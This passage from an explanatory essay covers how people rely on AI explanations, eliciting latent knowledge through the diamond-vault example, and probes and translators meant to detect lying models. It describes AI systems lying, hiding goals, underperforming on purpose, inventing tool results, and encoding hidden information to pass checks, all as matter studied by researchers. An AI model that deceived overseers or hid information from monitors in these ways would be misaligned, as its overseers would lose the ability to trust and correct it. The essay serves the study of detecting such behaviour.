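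*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In one experiment, 80 students each answered ten law school admission questions with suggestions from ChatGPT-5, which were right six times out of ten. Students who saw only the suggestions corrected 27.5 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 47.5 percent and accepted more of the right suggestions. They got 72.5 percent of the questions right overall, compared with the AI's 60 percent.

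Explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which people find the missing picture in a pattern. Students with written explanations corrected only 16 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group that had the AI's help, though the differences between those groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 percent. Seeing the explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 49 percent, but made them more confident.

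The difference between the tasks fits the idea that people check explanations more when checking takes less effort. A student can compare a written argument with a written question sentence by sentence, but has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. However, the visual explanations came from other models, including the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their quality may also have mattered. Each group had only 20 students. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

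### Using models that need no explainer

A more radical remedy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for in 2019, is to base high-stakes decisions on models simple enough for people to read directly. A separate explanation can't agree with a complicated model in every case, because it would then be a readable model that could replace the original. If it agrees in 90 percent of cases, a reader can't tell whether the present case is one of the other 10 percent.

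Rudin also disputed the common belief that simple models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as someone's age and criminal record, simple models often do about as well. In one of Rudin's examples, a model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences at any age. This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use and whose formula is secret.

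The apartment experiments support Rudin's claim about accuracy, since the model with two inputs predicted prices almost as well as the one with eight. The electricity program is also a good candidate for her approach, because an operator could learn to read its estimates of the level, trend and volatility of demand without a language model to put them into words.

But simple models lose accuracy in other areas. No short list of rules comes close to a large neural network at recognising photographs or writing text, where individual pixels or words mean little. Rudin and others have built image networks whose decisions are easier to follow because they compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but nobody has a comparably readable substitute for a language model.

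A simple model can also leave out an interaction that matters. A third bathroom adds much less value to an apartment with one bedroom than to one with four. Both apartment models only added up their inputs, so they could not represent this difference. They were accurate on average but badly wrong about the unusual apartment.

In the same experiments, people were worse at noticing the mistake when they could see inside the model, which is a reason to doubt that readable models protect their users from errors. I think this weakens Rudin's case more for some users than for others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the model's weak point by looking at the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and working out where this would go wrong. An auditor with time to examine a model before anyone uses it can benefit from reading it, while someone who has to price one apartment after another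 may only find it distracting.

### What helps a reader catch an error

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand the system better. Several of the more promising results come from giving readers evidence they can check.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and some had a language model's explanation. Readers of the passages worked faster than readers of the full article and judged the answers about as well. Readers of the explanations were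 also fast but caught fewer errors. As in the electricity test, the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes pointed out that the answer was wrong.

Links to sources can help in the same way. When Kim and colleagues gave people links but no explanation, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78 to 68 percent and acceptance of right answers rose from 67 to 73 percent. People clicked on a link only about 28 percent of the time. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 77 percent, perhaps because the explanation gave people less reason to look further.

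An explanation is also more useful if it is specific enough for readers to find its mistakes. One of the chatbot's explanations in that experiment claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. If the chatbot had written only that Brazil is by far the largest country in South America, readers would have had no figures to check. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. However, only three explanations contradicted themselves, and those questions may have differed in other respects.

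Readers may also benefit from hearing the case against an answer. When Palod and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, they accepted 47 percent of wrong answers, compared with 54 percent when they saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. The result is promising, but the group was small. Doubting an answer also helps only if the reader can find a better one. Bansal and colleagues had earlier explained the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure. People then followed its unsure advice less often, but their final answers were no more accurate.

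Seeing inside the apartment model did not make people worse at correcting its mistake in an experiment where all 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In another experiment, with 800 participants, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage of seeing inside the model. Such a warning requires a person or another program to recognise that the case is unusual. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forcing people to slow down made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice.

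For the electricity program, these results suggest showing the operator an independent measurement of demand next to the meter's reading. During the attack, the two would have differed by about 600 MW. Raval and colleagues propose giving the explainer such a measurement and asking it to report any disagreement, though they haven't tested this. Readers of activation translations have no independent measurement against which to check claims about what a model intends.

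## Whether a translator would report what is true or what people would believe

When people can't check what a translator tells them, they have to rely on how its developers trained it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of keeping AI systems safe. They looked for a training method that would guarantee that a translator reports what a model has registered, even in cases people can't judge, but did not find one.

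### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and other devices, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system is a prediction model, which takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

Suppose that in one plan, a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then takes the diamond. The predicted video appears to show the diamond still in place. But the model could only predict that video by computing that the screen would go up, so its internal state contains information about the tampering.

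Christiano and colleagues imagine training a second component, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People give it the correct answers in simple cases where they are sure, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the internal state records about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

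| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the door locks and the thief leaves | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: the thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible tape | No | No |
| After training: the thief puts up a perfect screen and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

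Both reporters answer all three training cases correctly, so training does not favor either one. A million more cases of the same kind would not help, because people can only label cases they are able to judge, and in those cases their conclusions match the truth.

Predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and make 10 such mistakes, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while a good enough human simulator matches all 1,000.

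### Better judges

More inventive data can rule out some human simulators. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the cases based on what they did. A reporter that imitates the people who were fooled would get some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates someone who considers every trick a person could think of would pass, and it would still miss a theft that relies on physics nobody knows.

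AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the same problem would return once the assistants had taught all they could. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the assistants could teach much less than the prediction model has learned. They compare a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. The second program might take much more compute to train.

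In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and how each could fail. One idea was to tag every training answer with how careful the judge had been, and later ask the reporter for the answer a far better judge would give. ARC objected that the training data do not determine what a reporter will do with a tag it has never seen.

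Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a language model to say whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. A judge gave the model 1 point for pointing out a wrong answer and 0.5 to 1.5 points for wrongly agreeing with it, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the judge could be flattered. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for a judge who could not be flattered at all. The model then wrongly agreed in 22 percent of its answers, compared with 48 percent for a model trained without labels.

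This is some evidence that a model can generalise to a better judge than it was trained with, though three of the nine training runs didn't produce the effect. The step was also fairly small, because honesty already earned more than flattery in about half of the training range. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on questions people can't judge.

### Simpler, faster or more consistent reporters

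If training can't distinguish the two reporters by their answers, it could penalise something else about the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tested such ideas in a kind of game, in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a conceivable situation where it fails. A single plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method, because the researchers wanted a method that would keep working with AI systems far more capable than today's.

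The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a dictionary from the prediction model's concepts to human ones. Penalising complex reporters during training could therefore favour the translator. But the dictionary grows with the prediction model, while the description of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 10,000 lines of code to describe how people reason about vaults and 3 lines to translate each concept. For a model with 1,000 concepts, the dictionary has 3,000 lines, so the penalty favours the direct translator. For a model with 10,000 concepts, it has 30,000 lines, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

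Training could also favour faster reporters. The direct translator can look up what the prediction model has already computed, whereas the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the video. But in a very large model, even looking something up could mean combining millions of numbers, and the conclusions people draw from an ordinary video may be easy to infer. Christiano and colleagues thought this idea was more promising than those they had considered up to that point, because a clever choice of training cases might make imitating people slow enough for training to favour the direct translator.

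A related idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the prediction, since the model should work out what happened to the diamond before it works out what the final video looks like. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is showing a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A reporter penalised for waiting would already answer that the diamond is safe.

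The third remedy is to look for inconsistencies between answers. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator answers "no" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then switches to "yes", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. People could notice the switch and penalise it.

A human simulator could avoid the penalty by also predicting which checks people will make and giving a false account that passes them. People would need to know which cases are nearly the same. They can go wrong if they judge this by how similar the model's activations are, because a model might store facts in something like sentences, where adding a "not" would change the activations only slightly but reverse the meaning.

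Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that some method works in every conceivable case.

### When the model has no concept of a diamond

The direct translator also can only work if the prediction model contains something to translate. That condition is easy to meet if the model merely stores familiar facts in an unfamiliar form. For example, the model might have no entry for "where the diamond is" but record what is at every point in space. A reporter could then find the points the diamond occupies and check whether they are inside the vault.

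Other models may have no such simple correspondence. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that predicts how societies behave from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. No part of that model obviously represents what a certain person wants. The model can still predict what that person would say, so training could easily produce a reporter that gives people the answer they expect.

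They worry most about models whose internal workings are too messy to count as concepts, but accept that language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, which would reduce the difficulty. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero faced a case between these two. They could pick up some of its unfamiliar ideas from examples but had no words for them.

A truthful translator may not be enough either. It can only report what the model represents, and a model built to predict a video may not need to represent everything people care about. *Is ELK enough?* describes prediction models for which a direct translator would say the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is, although the plan contains enough information to work out its location.

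### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested what happens in practice in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's mistake was to add 1 to the first digit of the sum, so for 17 + 25 a model should accept 42 for Alice and 52 for Bob.

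The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts only. In these prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model was going to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one, just as the vault's reporter could learn to report the truth or people's beliefs. Testing the probes on Bob's prompts showed which they had learned.

The probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between an untruthful probe and a truthful one. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method ranked true statements above false ones 79 percent of the time. The figure was 53 percent for probes trained to follow Bob and 87 percent for probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers, so the best method closed about three-quarters of the gap between them.

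The researchers also found the bad kind of reporter in later layers, where probes sometimes predicted what the model would say for Bob instead of what was true. They got their good results by using the earliest layer at which a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer.

They also tested the version of the consistency remedy that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This method needs no correct answers. It searches the activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1, so if one gets 0.9, the other gets about 0.1. On Bob's hard questions it closed only 54 percent of the gap, although it rarely followed the model's false answers. Consistency alone can't identify the truth, because what a person would believe about the diamond is consistent in the same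 way.

Another approach flagged suspicious cases without trying to find the right answer. A detector learned what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, then picked out cases that looked different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's about 95 percent of the time. In the vault, a similar detector might warn people that the video of the diamond had been produced in an unusual way, and they could then reject the plan without knowing what was wrong with it.

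These results are more encouraging than ARC's arguments, but the test was easier than the vault problem. The models were small, people could check the answers, and nothing in the training encouraged the models to hide information.

### Models trained to lie

Later experiments used models that had learned to conceal something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that the models in many earlier tests of this kind may have had no hidden truth for a detector to find. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to represent the sky as green, or it may repeat the sentence without representing anything about the sky.

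They therefore trained 13 models that revealed their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One believed that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

Three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of particular answers were right 81 to 85 percent of the time on models that had only been told to lie, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the models trained to lie, they were right 50 to 65 percent of the time. A language model that read the models' written reasoning was right 82 percent of the time, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

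To show that a model is lying, researchers first need to know what it believes, which is what a lie detector is supposed to find out. They can therefore only test detectors on lies they can uncover some other way, and the most worrying lies may be of a different kind.

In 2025, researchers reported probes that caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73 percent.

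*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results on eight models with hidden goals. Its probes typically ranked a lie above an honest denial about 90 percent of the time, but only 60 to 64 percent for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 40 percent of lies in the typical model. The translator, an activation oracle, caught 43 percent, barely more than the 39 percent caught by asking the models whether they had answered truthfully.

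When lies are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 denials are lies. A detector that catches 40 percent of the lies and flags 2 percent of the honest denials raises 40 correct alarms and 198 false ones. That can be good enough for choosing which conversations to investigate, but a single alarm isn't enough to conclude that a model lied.

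### What replaces human approval in an NLA

NLAs seem to avoid ARC's problem because their main reward depends on how well the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from its description, not on what people find convincing. If two activations differ because one records a theft and the other doesn't, a verbalizer that describes both as "the diamond is safe" scores lower because the reconstructor can't distinguish them.

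Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed nearly the same reward. They would have rewarded the vault's reporter for answers that helped a second model guess the prediction model's activations. The center awarded prizes for the idea but described two ways it could fail.

The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this when they reworded or translated NLA explanations. It could also hide information in its choice of facts. If nobody can check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can use claims about it as a code for something else. Translating the explanations wouldn't remove the code, because the false claims would still be there. People also can't tell from the video whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question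 as part of the code.

The reward also gives a verbalizer little incentive to mention facts that barely affect the activation. If the theft accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance, leaving it out lowers the verbalizer's score by only about 0.001, far less than the NLAs for Claude already lose. A safety researcher might care more about the theft than about everything else in the explanation.

Human-like judgement also comes back into the training in other ways. The verbalizer first learns to reproduce what Claude guessed from the text alone, so in ARC's terms it begins as a simulator, although of another AI's conclusions rather than a person's. Later training changes this only where a different description improves the reconstruction. Later researchers rewarded claims that a judge can verify, which brings back the judge's limits. People can also get explainers to give misleading explanations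 that still score well.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test that resembles the vault. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of its activations described the results as fake, with phrases such as "mock license records". The scores varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare different NLAs. A careful reader who knew about the broken tool could also have guessed that the records were invented, so the test doesn't clearly separate what the model had registered from what a reader would conclude. Denamganaï's experiment with hints came closer to separating the two, and the explanations failed in that experiment.

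Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to hope that an NLA will be more truthful than the model's own answers to questions. The verbalizer receives a single activation instead of the whole conversation, so it probably has less opportunity to work out a plausible story. It is also rewarded for describing the activation fully, so it may be honest even when the target model would not be. They don't claim to have shown either effect.

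### Which model should translate

A copy of the target model already uses the same concepts, so it has less to learn before it can describe them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models explained their own computations better than other models could. Its method trains a second personality inside the target model itself, with direct access to the model's internal states.

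But a copy may also share the target's aims. If the target has learned to hide something from people, the copy starts with the same tendency, and training removes it only if the hidden information helps with reconstruction. The one relevant test is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's model organism had learned to conceal its objective, but the verbalizer that started as a copy of it generally mentioned reward-model biases more often as training went on. Researchers had trained that concealment into a fairly small model, and it may have been easier to undo than a habit that served the model's own goals.

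A weaker model from another developer would be unlikely to share the target's aims, but it might lack some of the target's concepts. ARC's translation problem would then apply to it too. It could leave out a concept it lacked or describe the nearest one it had, and readers would have no way to tell.

Training the translator from an earlier version of the target could be a compromise. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs from versions of Claude saved before or early in reinforcement learning. These NLAs seem to work on other versions too, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. An early version would share most of the target's concepts but not the aims the target acquired later. However, it would also lack any later concepts, and it would be no safer if it already had the unwanted aims.

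People could also use several translators and compare their answers. ARC warned that agreement proves little, because translators that report what people would believe would also agree with one another. Disagreement is more useful, since it shows where to intervene on the model to find out which translator is right.

As Mallen and colleagues note, a method can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the others, provided it makes different mistakes. If the three methods in *Telling FIBS* missed lies independently of one another, then together they would catch about 79 percent of them:

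1 − 0.57 × 0.60 × 0.61 ≈ 0.79

Three translators together would also flag about 6 percent of honest answers, instead of 2 percent for one. If they all missed the same lies, the three would catch hardly more than the best one alone. Translators copied from the same model probably miss many of the same lies, which is a reason to include at least one with a different origin, even if it is weaker.
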